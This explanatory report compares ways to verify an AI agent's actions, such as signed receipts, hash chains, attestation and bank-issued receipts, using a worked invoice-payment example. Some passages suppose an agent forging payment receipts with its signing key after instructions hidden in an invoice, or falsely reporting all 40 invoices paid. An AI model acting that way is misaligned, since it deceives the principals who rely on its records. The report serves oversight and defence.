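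Write $L_i$ for the bytes of line $i$ and $m_i$ for the canonical bytes of its signed fields. Then

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(L_{i-1}), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the `prev_hash` inside $m_i$, $\sigma_i$ is the signature and $sk$ is the signer's private key. Because the signature covers $h_i$, it commits the signer to the previous line, and through that line to every earlier one.

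Sahu's link hashes the previous line exactly as the signer wrote it and forbids reformatting it first, so a checker can test the links without any canonical form. Farley's link hashes a version of the previous receipt that the checker has rebuilt with JCS. If somebody changes the last digit of the account number above and the checker's software rounds the old and new numbers to the same value, the signature passes in both formats, and so does Farley's link. Sahu's link would fail at the next record because the bytes of the line have changed.

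Sahu's method requires more careful storage. If a database adds spaces or reorders names, every signature still passes but the links break, so a harmless change looks like tampering. Storing the log as a plain file avoids this.

Another weakness is that Sahu lets operators add fields that the signature does not cover. The next record's link protects these fields, so those in the last record are unprotected until another record follows.

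### Checking the log

The checker needs the log and a copy of the signer's public key from somewhere else. Sahu's procedure goes through the log line by line:

1. Read the line as JSON.
2. Check that the required fields are present and of the right type.
3. Rebuild the canonical bytes.
4. Check the signature against those bytes, using the public key in the receipt.
5. Hash the previous line and compare the result with `prev_hash`. The first line must have no `prev_hash`.
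6. Compare the public key in the receipt with the key already known to belong to the expected signer.

The checker must report where a failure occurred. It must not skip a line it cannot parse, because that line could be forged.

Step 6 is the easiest to leave out, because the signature matches the key in the receipt and the check appears to work. But anyone can generate a new pair of keys, invent 40 payments, sign them all and pass the first five steps. The sample checker in Microsoft's lesson has this flaw because it takes the key from the receipt and never compares it with a known one. The lesson also recommends publishing the public key with each receipt to protect against deletions, but a forger can replace that key along with the signature.

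Farley forbids checkers from trusting a key just because it came with the receipt, and calls a signature checked that way "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. Farley added the rule to the draft after a public test of an earlier revision exposed the gap. Farley's receipts hold only an identifier for the key, and the checker gets the key itself from a source such as the signer's authenticated website or the checker's own settings. The company with 40 invoices would only need to receive the key with the contract and file it before the first payment.

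If a receipt summarises another record, the checker must also compare the two. In Zhou's system, each receipt repeats fields from an entry in a separate audit log. Zhou signed receipts that contradicted their own entries, using the real signing procedure and a key made for research, so the signatures were valid. The checking program did not detect five kinds of contradiction. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, it rejected the same receipts.

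Checking one receipt took about 174 milliseconds on Zhou's laptop-class processor, so checking 40 would take about seven seconds, which is too little time to justify skipping any of these steps.

### What happens when someone edits the second of three records

A log holds receipts for INV-2290, INV-2291 and INV-2292, in that order. If somebody changes the amount in the second record from 184050 to 148050, which checks fail depends on what else that person does.

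| What the editor does | Signature (step 4) | Link (step 5) | Known key (step 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes record 2 only | Fails at 2 | Fails at 3 | Passes |
| Also updates `prev_hash` in record 3 | Fails at 2 and 3 | Passes | Passes |
| Signs records 2 and 3 again with a new key | Passes | Passes | Fails at 2 and 3 |
| Signs records 2 and 3 again with the genuine key | Passes | Passes | Passes |

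In the simplest case, the old signature on record 2 is not valid for the new amount, and the hash stored in record 3 no longer matches record 2. Record 3's own signature is still valid because record 3 hasn't changed. Sahu's draft includes a similar test. It changes a user's name from "alice" to "mallory", and the checker must report a bad signature on that line and a broken link on the next.

Repairing the link invalidates the record's signature, because `prev_hash` is one of the signed fields. An editor who re-signs the records with a new key can make all the signatures and links valid, and only comparing that key with the known key reveals the change. Microsoft's sample checker would accept such a log if the records were in the checker's format.

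Anyone who holds the genuine key can change record 3 and still pass every check. Only an earlier copy of the record or of its hash, kept elsewhere, could expose the change.

### What a valid receipt proves

When all six steps succeed, the company knows that somebody with access to the known signer's private key signed these exact values, and that neither the values nor the earlier lines have changed since. In a dispute, an operator whose key signed "amount_cents: 184050" cannot claim that its log gave another figure unless it argues that somebody stole the key.

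A valid receipt does not prove that the payment was correct. If the agent misreads the invoice and pays $18,405, the receipt will show $18,405. The receipt also does not prove that the operator applied the policy it names. The `actor` field is only the signer's statement unless an outside identity system confirms it.

The time, likewise, is whatever the signer entered. The links show the order in which the records were made, since the hash in record 3 can't be computed until record 2 exists. But the payments may have happened in a different order, because a signer who writes up the day's payments in the evening can record them in any order.

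The receipt also cannot show that the signer was uncompromised. Anyone who steals the key, or takes over the machine that uses it, can produce valid receipts for payments that never happened. Receipts cannot reveal unrecorded payments either, and someone can delete records from the end of the log without breaking the links between those that remain.

Farley warns that an "allow" receipt does not show that the tool ran, let alone succeeded. Toraman (2026), in *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts*, similarly distinguishes the contents of the record from the claim that a physical effect occurred. Sahu's receipt, unlike Farley's, includes an outcome, but this is only the signer's account.

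### Sahu's and Farley's formats compared

| | Sahu | Farley |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | An attempted action and its outcome | A decision to allow, deny, limit or hold an action |
| What the signature covers | The named fields, including `params` | Everything in the receipt's payload |
| Canonical form | Its own fixed order, with sorted names inside `params` | JCS |
| Link to the previous receipt | Required after the first; hashes the line as written | Optional; hashes a rebuilt canonical version |
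| Public key | In the receipt, for comparison with a known key | Obtained from outside the receipt |
| Signature schemes | Ed25519, with room for an additional one | Ed25519 by default, with two alternatives |
| Hiding individual fields | Through a separate draft | Built in as an option |

Sahu's format is better for checking the company's 40 payments because one receipt can hold the amount, the invoice and the bank's reply. Farley's standard decision receipt records the tool and the decision but has no field for the payee. Farley's spending receipt records an amount and a currency, but it deliberately leaves out the agent's identity and has no field for the payee or invoice, so two payments of the same amount would be hard to tell apart. Farley expects a separate receipt for the execution, but none of the draft's six receipt types is designed for that.

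Farley's draft is more careful about the policy. It specifies how to compute the policy digest from the exact policy files, so an outsider with the files can recompute it. The method hashes each file separately, because joining them first would make files containing "ab" and "c" indistinguishable from files containing "a" and "bc". Sahu's `params` could hold a digest computed the same way, to combine the strengths of both formats.

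Both drafts date from August 2026 and appear to be the latest revisions as of early October. Sahu's is the first revision and expires on 17 February 2027, while Farley's is the fourth and expires on 2 March 2027. The IETF's page for Farley's previous revision lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream, and its history shows no adoption by a working group. An Internet-Draft lasts at most six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF says others should cite it only as work in progress. JCS is further along. The RFC Editor has published it in the series that also contains the internet standards, although it was contributed independently of the IETF and is informational rather than a standard.

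Changes to Farley's draft have already affected early users. One revision was inconsistent about what the signature covered, giving the canonical bytes in one place and their SHA-256 hash in another. The current revision allows only the canonical bytes. Microsoft presents its lesson as following Farley's format, but the lesson signs the hash, so a checker built to the current revision would reject its receipts.

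Competing formats add to the uncertainty. Sahu cites seven other drafts for similar records, and *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes further projects outside the IETF, including Otto Jongerius's open specification *Agent Receipts*. A company that wants to read its receipts in five years should write the format and its revision number into the contract, and keep copies of the draft and a working checker.

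### Hiding amounts and account numbers

Receipts may end up with auditors, courts or business partners, and people keep them for years. Sahu therefore advises against putting message text, file contents or personal data into them. A receipt can contain a hash (also called a *digest*) of the content instead.

A digest hides a long, unpredictable document well, but not a value that an outsider can guess. The 40 invoices total $86,000, so each must be for one of 8.6 million possible amounts in whole cents. An ordinary laptop can hash all of these with SHA-256 within seconds and find the one that matches the receipt. Trying every possible account number takes longer, but an outsider with a list of the company's likely suppliers needs to try only the accounts on that list.

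Hashed content can be recovered by trying every possible value if there are few enough of them, which Microsoft's lesson overlooks when it says that hashing keeps the content private. In its example, the agent searches for flights and the receipt stores a hash of the departure and arrival airports. Airport codes have three letters, so there are at most 309 million pairs, which a laptop could try in several minutes. Farley's format can leak content in a different way, because it lets a receipt include the first 256 characters of a tool's input or output along with the digest. For a short payment request, that could be the entire content.

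The remedy is a *salt*, a random string that the signer combines with the value before hashing. For an amount $v$ and a salt $s$, the receipt stores

$$c = \mathrm{SHA256}(s \,\|\, v).$$

Farley requires a salt of at least 16 random bytes, so there are at least $2^{128}$ possible salts. An outsider who guesses the right amount still cannot confirm the guess without the salt. To prove the amount, the company gives the auditor $s$ and $v$, and the auditor recomputes $c$. The company cannot pass off a different amount, because it would have to find another input with the same hash.

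The salt has to stay out of the receipt. If it is printed beside the digest, an outsider can include it in every guess and recover the amount as easily as before. Each field in each receipt also needs its own salt. Otherwise equal amounts would produce equal digests, and revealing the salt for one payment would expose the others. The company must keep a safe copy of the salts, because without them it cannot prove what a digest stands for.

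Farley's optional privacy mode applies this to several fields at once. The signer combines each field's name, value and salt, hashes the result, and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. Only the tree's root goes into the signed receipt. The company can then show an auditor the amount, its salt and the neighbouring hashes in the tree, without revealing the supplier's account. Including the field's name prevents anyone from presenting a hidden invoice number as the amount.

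In the sample receipt, `payee_digest` is a salted digest of the supplier's account number, while the amount is readable. This is a reasonable compromise if only the company and its operator will see the log, since the company can compare amounts with the bank's records directly. If outsiders will see it, the amounts should be salted digests too, and the operator has to give the company every salt along with the receipts.

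## Choosing who signs the record

How much a signed receipt can be trusted depends on who holds the signing key. If the agent's own process holds it, a confused or manipulated agent can sign receipts for payments it never made. Neither the agent nor its operator can do this when the bank holds the key. But a more independent signer often has less information about how the payment came about. The bank sees the payment request, but not the rule that approved it or the model that generated it.

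### The agent process

Signet, an open-source tool for signing agents' actions, started with the agent as the only signer. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to call tools offered by other programs, known as MCP servers. A small library in the agent's process signs each call, adds a receipt to a local log and forwards the call. Adopting it takes about three lines of code and no change to the server. According to Signet's early documentation, such a receipt proves that the agent's key signed an intention to call a tool, but not that the server received the call.

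The weak point is where the key is stored. Signet keeps keys in the user's home folder with permissions that block the machine's other users, but an agent that can run shell commands often runs under that same user's account. Signet also has a command that signs any tool name and parameters typed after it, without sending anything. An agent with shell access and the key's passphrase could use this command to produce 40 payment receipts without contacting the bank. Instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice could prompt it to do this.

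### The runtime and the operator's gateway

The runtime makes the tool calls, so it handles each request to the bank and each reply. If the operator keeps the signing key where the model's commands can't reach it, the model can't sign a receipt for a call that the runtime didn't make. This is enough to expose an explicit overclaim, because an agent that paid 31 invoices and wrote "All 40 paid" would have only 31 receipts.

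But anyone who administers the machine can alter the runtime or use its key. That matters less when the principal is also the operator. Zhang designed a recorder for people who run agents on their own computers and distrust only the agent. It added a median of less than 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second, so speed is not a reason to avoid using a recorder. When the company hires an operator, the same recorder protects the company from the agent but not from the operator.

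A runtime can also miss actions by other programs on the machine. Khare, describing the experimental tool AgentTrace, notes that a process monitor cannot stop an action outside the process it owns.

A *gateway* is a separate program between the runtime and the outside services. Microsoft's specification for one, *MCP Security Gateway*, requires it to intercept all tool calls and responses, refuse a call when a component fails, and record every decision. If the gateway runs on its own machine, an attacker who takes over the agent's machine doesn't have the gateway's key, but the operator does. The specification also uses HMACs to sign messages, and these cannot settle a dispute between parties who share the secret.

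The company could run the gateway itself, keep the bank credential there, and give the operator's agent no other route to the account. The operator could then neither forge the gateway's records nor pay anyone without creating one. Somebody at the company would have to maintain the server, and payments would stop whenever it failed. For a company that already manages its own servers, this probably gives the most protection for the effort among the options that need no help from the bank.

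### Two signatures from one party

Signet later added *bilateral signing*, in which the agent signs the request and the MCP server signs the response. When separate firms hold the two keys, neither can disown its half of the exchange. *Notarized Agents* describes this feature, but its comparison of systems marks Signet as lacking receiver-side signing.

Whether the mark is fair depends on the deployment. Signet 0.9 introduced a proxy that adds both signatures to a local log without changing the server. An unchanged server has no signing key for this purpose, so both signatures must come from the side running the proxy. A listing of version 0.11 on Glama, a directory of MCP tools, recommends bilateral receipts "when you control both sides".

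Even a real server signature may come from the operator, because operators often run their own MCP server as an adapter in front of a bank's interface. Before treating a bilateral receipt as two pieces of evidence, the company should ask who created the second key and whose machine stores it.

### Remote attestation

Special hardware can limit what the operator can do with its own machine. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and its administrators. *Remote attestation* lets an outsider check which program started inside. The check depends on what IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) calls a *root of trust*, a component that the outsider accepts as trustworthy and relies on for evidence about the others.

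The procedure combines a description in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) with one by Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*:

1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a *measurement* $m$, a hash of the program's code and configuration.
2. The company sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
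3. The program handles an input $x$, obtains a result $r$ and computes $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$.
4. The hardware platform signs a report containing $m$, $d$ and the nonce, with a key that the operator cannot read.
5. The company checks the signature against the platform's published key, compares $m$ with the hash of the program it approved, and checks $d$ and the nonce.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on rented Amazon servers. They placed a *guardrail*, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs, inside the TEE. To simulate a dishonest developer, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed report in 100 and the agent's response in another 100, and the checks caught every change.

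The protection slowed responses by 34% on average. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took about five. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one. Running it all year would cost about $1,700 instead of $91, but an agent that needs it for an hour a month to pay invoices would cost 19 cents a month. The larger expense is the engineering work to fit the software into a TEE and maintain a list of approved measurements.

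In the design by Jin and colleagues, the hardware measures the guardrail before the developer's private agent loads, so the report does not identify the agent. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. A guardrail that does run can still make mistakes, and one of those tested caught only 54% of unsafe content.

Attestation at launch also misses later changes. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as well established but continuous attestation as "largely undefined". *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system that attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer stay within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what a principal wants to know, but a monitor inside a computing cluster cannot observe what happens at a bank.

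The company also needs to know what the program behind the approved hash does. If the operator refuses to reveal its code, a matching hash proves only that an unknown program ran unmodified. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests having an auditor inspect the code privately and publish a verdict tied to its hash. Anyone who later receives a report with that hash can rely on the audit without seeing the code.

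Attestation moves trust from the operator to the hardware maker, the cloud provider and whoever wrote the measured program. It also assumes that no attacker can physically tamper with the machine. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems. An operator that keeps the servers on its own premises has the physical access needed for such an attack. If the company wants attestation as a check on the operator, it should therefore insist on hardware in a cloud provider's data centre.

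### What TRACE binds together

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for putting attestation results and details of an agent's session into one signed record. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The foundation announced on 25 August 2026 that it would take over TRACE's governance (Linux Foundation, 2026).

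The sample record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the page for the format's software package, happens to describe a payments agent. It binds together

- the agent's identity,
- the model's name and version, with a hash of its weights (the numbers that define the model),
- the type of hardware and its measurement,
- a hash of the policy, and whether the system enforced it,
- the sensitivity of the data,
- a hash of the record of tool calls, and the number of calls,
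- how someone built the software,
- an outside verifier's judgement of the attestation,
- a link to a public log and the key for checking the record.

If the vendor hosts the model, the operator's hardware never holds the weights and cannot hash them, so the hash has to come from the vendor. The enforcement field matters because a gateway can log forbidden calls but still let them through. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes an advisory mode that does this in cMCP, an open-source gateway that issues TRACE records. It also describes a software mode for trying out the program, whose records carry a signature but no hardware proof.

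cMCP records the tool's name, the class of data and the policy's decision for each call. For the company's invoices, a perfect TRACE record would therefore show 40 allowed calls to a payment tool under the approved policy. It would not show the amounts, the suppliers or whether the money arrived.

OPAQUE's chief executive went further, saying that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes more precisely that the records currently cover the gateway's boundary, meaning which tools the agent called, what the policy decided about each call and which policy was loaded. They do not yet cover the tool server's response, which is left for future work.

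This gap allows a false payment record. Suppose the operator runs an attested gateway in front of an ordinary MCP server that is supposed to pass requests to the bank. If that server discards a request and replies "success", the gateway's record will accurately show that it ran the right program and applied the right policy, even though no money has moved.

Jin and colleagues note that a measured program can use *certificate pinning*, which means it connects only to a server with a known certificate. If the program connected directly to the bank this way, its report could include an authentic copy of the bank's reply, which would be good evidence that the bank accepted the payment. The report still would not show whether the payment was returned two days later, because an attestation covers a program's inputs and outputs, while the transfer takes place in other companies' systems.

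TRACE is also new, and its software is a developer preview that may still change. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but download counts usually include automated installations, so they don't show how many organisations use it.

### The receiving service

The bank knows what request it received and how it responded, and it does not depend on the operator. Juan Figuera's *Notarized Agents* proposes Sello, a protocol in which each service an agent calls signs its own receipt and addresses it to the principal.

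Before the first payment, the company creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The public key goes into the *authorisation token*, the signed credential that the agent presents to the bank. The issuer's signature covers the key, so the agent cannot substitute another key without invalidating the token.

For each payment, the bank

1. checks the token's signature and reads the company's public key from it,
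2. carries out the request or refuses it,
3. writes a record with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the result and the time,
4. encrypts the record so that only the company can read it,
5. signs the encrypted record and a readable header, which contains a hash of the token, an identifier for the bank's key and the address of a log,
6. sends the result to that log, which returns a proof that the entry is in it.

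The log is a *transparency log*, an append-only Merkle tree that anyone can search. Independent *witnesses* countersign its root, so the log's operator cannot rewrite old entries unnoticed.

The company can look up what the agent did without involving the operator. It hashes the token and queries each log it trusts for entries with that hash. For each entry, it confirms that the header identifies the log that supplied it, then checks the log's proof against the countersigned root. Next it finds the bank's public key in a signed registry and uses it to check the signature. Finally, it decrypts the record with its own private key.

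The company should also arrange for the bank to issue tokens only at the company's request. Otherwise, the operator might be able to obtain another token for the same account, with its own encryption key inside, and the company could neither find nor read the receipts for payments made with that token.

The contents of the record also need planning. By default it holds only hashes of the request and the reply, not the amount. To match a receipt to INV-2291, the company would need the exact request, or would have to rebuild it field by field from the approved list. Sello lets a service add its own fields, and a bank's receipts would be far more useful if those fields included the amount and transfer number.

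Encryption hides all this from outsiders, but they can read the header. They could count how many receipts a bank had issued for one token without learning whose token it was.

#### Sello's running costs

A receipt takes up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request. Creating one took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took about 0.28. These are Figuera's own measurements on an Apple laptop, with a simulated log inside the same program, so they leave out the time to send a receipt over a network. A bank could send the receipt after replying to the agent. At these speeds, the company could check 40 receipts in about 11 milliseconds of computing time, and the bank's computing costs would be trivial.

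#### False receipts from the service

Nobody can forge a bank's receipt without the bank's key. If a thief steals the key, the bank revokes it, and the company rejects receipts that entered the log after the revocation. Sello takes the entry time from the log's clock, which the thief cannot set. Forgeries that entered the log between the theft and the revocation would still pass.

A service could also conspire with the operator. Figuera concedes that one false receipt would not reveal this and suggests comparing records from several services, since a real action often leaves records at more than one. For a payment, the supplier's bank is the natural second source to check. A large bank seems very unlikely to conspire with a software firm over $86,000. The danger is greater with a small service that the operator owns or recommended.

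Honest mistakes are a more likely problem for the company. A bank that sends money to the wrong account may sign a receipt for the right one, and it has an interest in defending its record. The bank signs when it handles the call, so if the money is later returned, recording that would require another receipt, which the protocol's steps for an agent's call do not produce.

#### Why no service issues these receipts

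Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A bank that issued receipts would have to write software, protect another key and create signed evidence that customers could use against it. Its customers don't currently ask for receipts.

Figuera sees three ways this could change. Regulators could prescribe a receipt format, perhaps to meet the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems. Payment networks for agents could refuse to settle with services that issue no receipts. Or customers could pay more for services that do. An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, so the first route may not help this company. Payment networks look more promising, because a network can impose one rule on all its members and already handles disputes between them. The company controls none of the three, so Sello is a good model for what to ask of a bank but not a basis for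 the company's plans.

### Evidence that services already supply

Many services already sign some of their messages for other reasons. These signed messages are cruder than Sello receipts, but a company can start collecting them today.

#### Signed confirmation emails

Most large organisations sign outgoing email with DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a standard meant to help mail servers recognise forged messages. The sender's server hashes the message body, signs that hash together with chosen header lines, and adds the signature to the header. The sender publishes the public key in its entry in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of addresses.

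If the bank emails a confirmation for $1,840.50, a valid DKIM signature shows that a server with the bank's key signed that text. The operator cannot change the amount without invalidating the signature, even if the message passes through its mailbox. Unlike an HMAC, the signature can also convince a third party.

There are several ways to lose or overrate this evidence:

- A screenshot or a forwarded copy is not enough. The checker needs the original message with its full header.
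- Domains replace their keys and remove the old ones from the directory. The company should check each message when it arrives and keep a copy of the public key, preferably with a timestamp from an outside authority.
- The signature belongs to a domain, so a message from a lookalike domain can pass the check. The company has to compare the domain with the bank's real one.
- Some signatures cover only the beginning of the body, so somebody could add text at the end.
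- The email may be vague. "We have received your transfer request" confirms acceptance, and banks often hide most of the account number.

#### Signed webhooks

A *webhook* is a message that a service sends automatically to a web address when something happens, such as the return of a transfer. Unlike a receipt written at the time of the call, a webhook can report events that happen days later.

Many services, including Stripe and GitHub, authenticate webhooks with an HMAC, so anyone who holds the shared secret can write messages that pass the check. If the bank sends its webhooks to the operator this way, the operator holds the secret and could send the company forty forged reports of settled transfers.

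The company can fix this by registering an address that it controls and keeping the secret there. It then knows that each message came from the bank, although, as with any HMAC, it could not prove this to a court. Some services avoid that problem by signing webhooks with a private key instead. In either case, the company must store the exact bytes it received. It should also not assume that nothing happened just because no webhook arrived, since delivery can fail.

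#### Notarised TLS sessions

When a customer logs in to a bank's website, TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, proves to the browser that it has reached the bank's server. It does not let the customer prove anything about the session to others afterwards, because both sides use shared secret keys and the customer could use them to fabricate a transcript.

TLS notarisation, as in the open-source project TLSNotary, adds a third party called a notary. The customer's software and the notary each hold part of the customer's secret keys, and they operate the connection through a joint computation that reveals neither part to the other. The customer's software commits to the data it received before it learns the notary's part, so it cannot invent the bank's replies. The notary signs the commitment without reading the page. The customer can later reveal one line, such as a transfer's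 status, and keep the account balance hidden.

The result shows that a server with the bank's certificate sent that line during that session. The bank doesn't have to cooperate or even know. But if the notary and the customer conspire, they can forge a session, so the operator must not supply the notary. The joint computation also slows the connection and uses much more data than normal. The page shows only the payment's status at that moment.

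The company rarely needs notarisation if it has its own login, because it can look at the account itself. Notarisation is useful when only the operator has a login and the company wants proof, or when the company has to convince an outside auditor without handing over its password.

### Proofs about conditions and computations

Cryptography can also prove that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data, using a *zero-knowledge proof*. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that agents attach such proofs to their actions. An agent would have to prove that a payment satisfies an agreed policy before the payment is made.

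Gabbay's method turns the policy into arithmetic in which zero means "true" and any positive number means "false". The condition $t = t'$ becomes $(t - t')^2$, which is zero only when the two values are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each is zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is.

Take the rule that each of the 40 payments must match its approved amount and account. For invoice $x$, let $a_x$ and $k_x$ be the approved amount in cents and account number, and let $p_x$ and $q_x$ be the amount and account in the payment request. The rule holds exactly when

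$$\sum_{x=1}^{40}\left[(p_x - a_x)^2 + (q_x - k_x)^2\right] = 0.$$

If one payment is a cent too high, the sum is 1 and the rule fails. When the sum is zero, a proof system can produce a short certificate of this, which the bank or an auditor can check without redoing the calculation. A zero-knowledge version lets an auditor do this without seeing the suppliers' account numbers.

The agent supplies $p_x$ and $q_x$ itself, so it could copy the approved list into both sides of the formula without ever contacting the bank. The certificate would still be valid, because the numbers match. It is also issued before the payment, so it cannot record the outcome. Gabbay adds that a certificate does not show that the policy was the right one. A duplicate invoice on the approved list would still satisfy the rule.

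Other systems prove that a program ran correctly on a given input, but they leave the same gap, because a program can correctly add up 40 fictitious payments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also points out that a proof about some code does not show that the agent in front of you is running that code. Jin and colleagues say that certifying properties of AI models with zero-knowledge proofs takes a prohibitive amount of computation, although 80 comparisons of whole numbers are a far smaller task.

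These proofs become more useful when the bank has signed the input. The company could prove to an auditor that a signed bank statement contains 40 transfers matching its approved list, without showing the rest of the statement. The bank's signature then provides the evidence about the money, and the proof only protects the company's privacy.

### Matching the signer to the stakes

| Signer | What it observes | Who could make it sign a falsehood | Cost to adopt |
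|---|---|---|---|
| Agent process | The calls the agent intends to make | The agent, anyone who manipulates it, the operator | A few lines of code |
| Runtime | Requests it sends and replies it receives | The operator, or an attacker on its machine | Small; about a millisecond per action in Zhang's system |
| Operator's gateway | Traffic that passes through it, and policy decisions | The operator | A separate server and its upkeep |
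| Attested hardware | Inputs and outputs of the measured program | The hardware maker, the cloud provider, someone with physical access, or anyone who exploits a flaw in the program | Special servers, slower responses and considerable engineering |
| Receiving service, with Sello | The calls that reach it, and its own response | The service, or a thief with its key | Little computing, but the service has to agree, and none has |
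| Receiving service, with existing messages | Whatever the email, webhook or web page reports, sometimes including later events | The service; also anyone with a shared webhook secret, or a notary and customer acting together | Setup on the company's side; notarisation takes more work |

A workable rule is to choose the cheapest signer whose key is inaccessible to anyone the company has reason to doubt. If the company runs the agent itself and can easily undo its mistakes, such as when it sorts backed-up files, the runtime's signature is good enough. When a hired operator's agent spends money or sends messages to outsiders, the company also needs evidence sent to it directly by the receiving service. If the company may have to convince a court or an auditor, that evidence should carry a public-key signature. Attested hardware is worth adding when a dispute could depend on whether the operator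 applied a particular approval rule, because the bank cannot know that.

For the 40 invoices, this means using runtime receipts from the operator, plus the bank's webhooks and confirmation emails sent to addresses the operator cannot access. If the company estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that the operator falsifies a given run, and would lose the whole $86,000 if that happened, its expected loss is $86 per run. That justifies spending an afternoon setting up the bank's messages, but not months building an attested gateway for one batch of invoices a month.

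## Checking whether records are missing

The checks described so far test only the records that the company has. Even if the signer is trustworthy, a set of receipts can pass every check and still leave out the one payment that went wrong, because the receipt for that payment may never have reached the company.

Suppose the agent makes five payments one afternoon and sends the fourth to the wrong account. If somebody without the signing key deletes record 4, the chain exposes the deletion, because record 5 contains record 4's hash. But there are four other ways for the company to miss that payment:

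| What happened | Records the company sees | Why they pass every check |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime never recorded payment 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | The signer linked record 5 to record 3 from the start |
| Somebody cut off the end of the log | 1, 2, 3 | Record 3 contains nothing about later records |
| The key holder rebuilt the log | 1, 2, 3, 4\*, 5\* | Record 4\* names the right account, and the key holder signed it and 5\* afresh |
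| A public log returned only some of the bank's receipts | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Each receipt is valid by itself, and nothing links the bank's receipts to each other |

A rebuilt log requires someone dishonest, but records can also go missing by accident. A crash can stop the runtime from writing a record, a failed backup can lose the end of a log, and a faulty search index can hide an entry. Sahu therefore tells users that a valid chain supports the claim that nobody without the key has altered the log, but not the claim that the log shows everything the agent did.

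### Sequence numbers

Sahu's format gives each record a unique identifier but no number, so when a link fails, a checker can't tell how many records are missing. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) numbers the records from 0. If the company holds numbers 0, 1, 2 and 4, it knows exactly one is missing. If it holds two different records with the same number, the signer has signed two versions of events. The checker must also require the whole chain from record 0, so the operator can't start the log at a convenient point.

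Toraman requires the checker to report six problems separately: a broken link, a missing number, a repeated number, mixed chains, mixed customers, and a change of key by one agent. In July 2026, someone else's program found an integrity problem in all 23 deliberately faulty files then in Toraman's test collection.

However, the same signer produces both the numbers and the records. A payment that the runtime never recorded gets no number, a log cut off after its third record is still numbered correctly from 0 to 2, and a key holder who rebuilds the log can renumber it. Numbering would help most with the bank's receipts. If the bank numbered its Sello receipts separately for each token, the company would notice if a log left out the fourth receipt but returned the rest.

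An operator can also hide a whole chain. Toraman's format doesn't allow an agent to change keys within a chain, so an operator that replaces a key has to start a new chain, and the old chain contains no record of the new one. The company should require the operator to announce every chain when opening it.

### A signed count and hash, kept by an outsider

To detect that records are missing from the end of a log, or that the log has been rebuilt, the company needs a fact about the log that the operator can't change later. According to Sahu, the minimum is a signed statement of the chain's identity, the number of records and the hash of the latest one. Toraman defines a similar statement, a *checkpoint*, that gives the highest sequence number instead of the count.

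Let $N$ be the number of records and $H_N$ the hash of the last one. After the fifth payment, the statement contains $N = 5$ and $H_5$. If the operator later hands over only three records, the count shows that two are missing. If it hands over five records but has altered the fourth, the count matches but the hash does not, because a change to record 4 changes the link inside record 5. Even if the operator signs both records again, the new record 5 won't have the hash $H_5$.

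The company has to receive each checkpoint as the operator makes it. Toraman points out that a checkpoint never expires and that the signer chooses the time written in it. An operator that wants to hide payments 4 and 5 could therefore cut the log after record 3 and present the genuine checkpoint from that moment, and the two would match. Sending checkpoints on a schedule limits this. If the operator sends one every hour, on the hour, it can still alter the record of a payment made at 2:10 until 3:00. A checkpoint is only a few hundred bytes, so the operator could easily send one after each of the 40 payments.

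Reading a checkpoint takes some care:

- A log that has grown since the checkpoint is normal, provided the record at the checkpoint's position still has the right hash. Toraman's own reference software doesn't yet make this distinction, so it can raise an alarm over a healthy log.
- A real mismatch doesn't reveal its cause. Somebody may have deleted records, the signer may have kept two histories, or the signer may have made a mistake.
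- Without a checkpoint, the company can't say that the log is complete. It can only say that it has not checked the end.
- The company should accept checkpoints only from a key it has listed for the agent that opened the chain. Otherwise anyone with another key that the company trusts could delete the latest records and sign a checkpoint for the shorter log.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that applies the same idea. The package runs inside an agent and records each action as a line in a hash-chained file. Anyone can check the file without a key, but anyone who can edit it can also recompute the hashes to hide the change. Kuan's remedy is a witness outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. He plans to fund the project by running a witness as a hosted service.

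A witness run by the operator would be worthless to the company, but the company doesn't have to hire an outside one. The operator doesn't control the company, so the company can receive the statements itself, in a mailbox the operator can't access. If the operator signs the statements, the company can also use them in a dispute. For example, the operator would find it hard to explain why it signed a count of five records but a log of only three. An outside witness is worth paying for when the company has to prove when it received a statement, or when its own customers want to check on the company.

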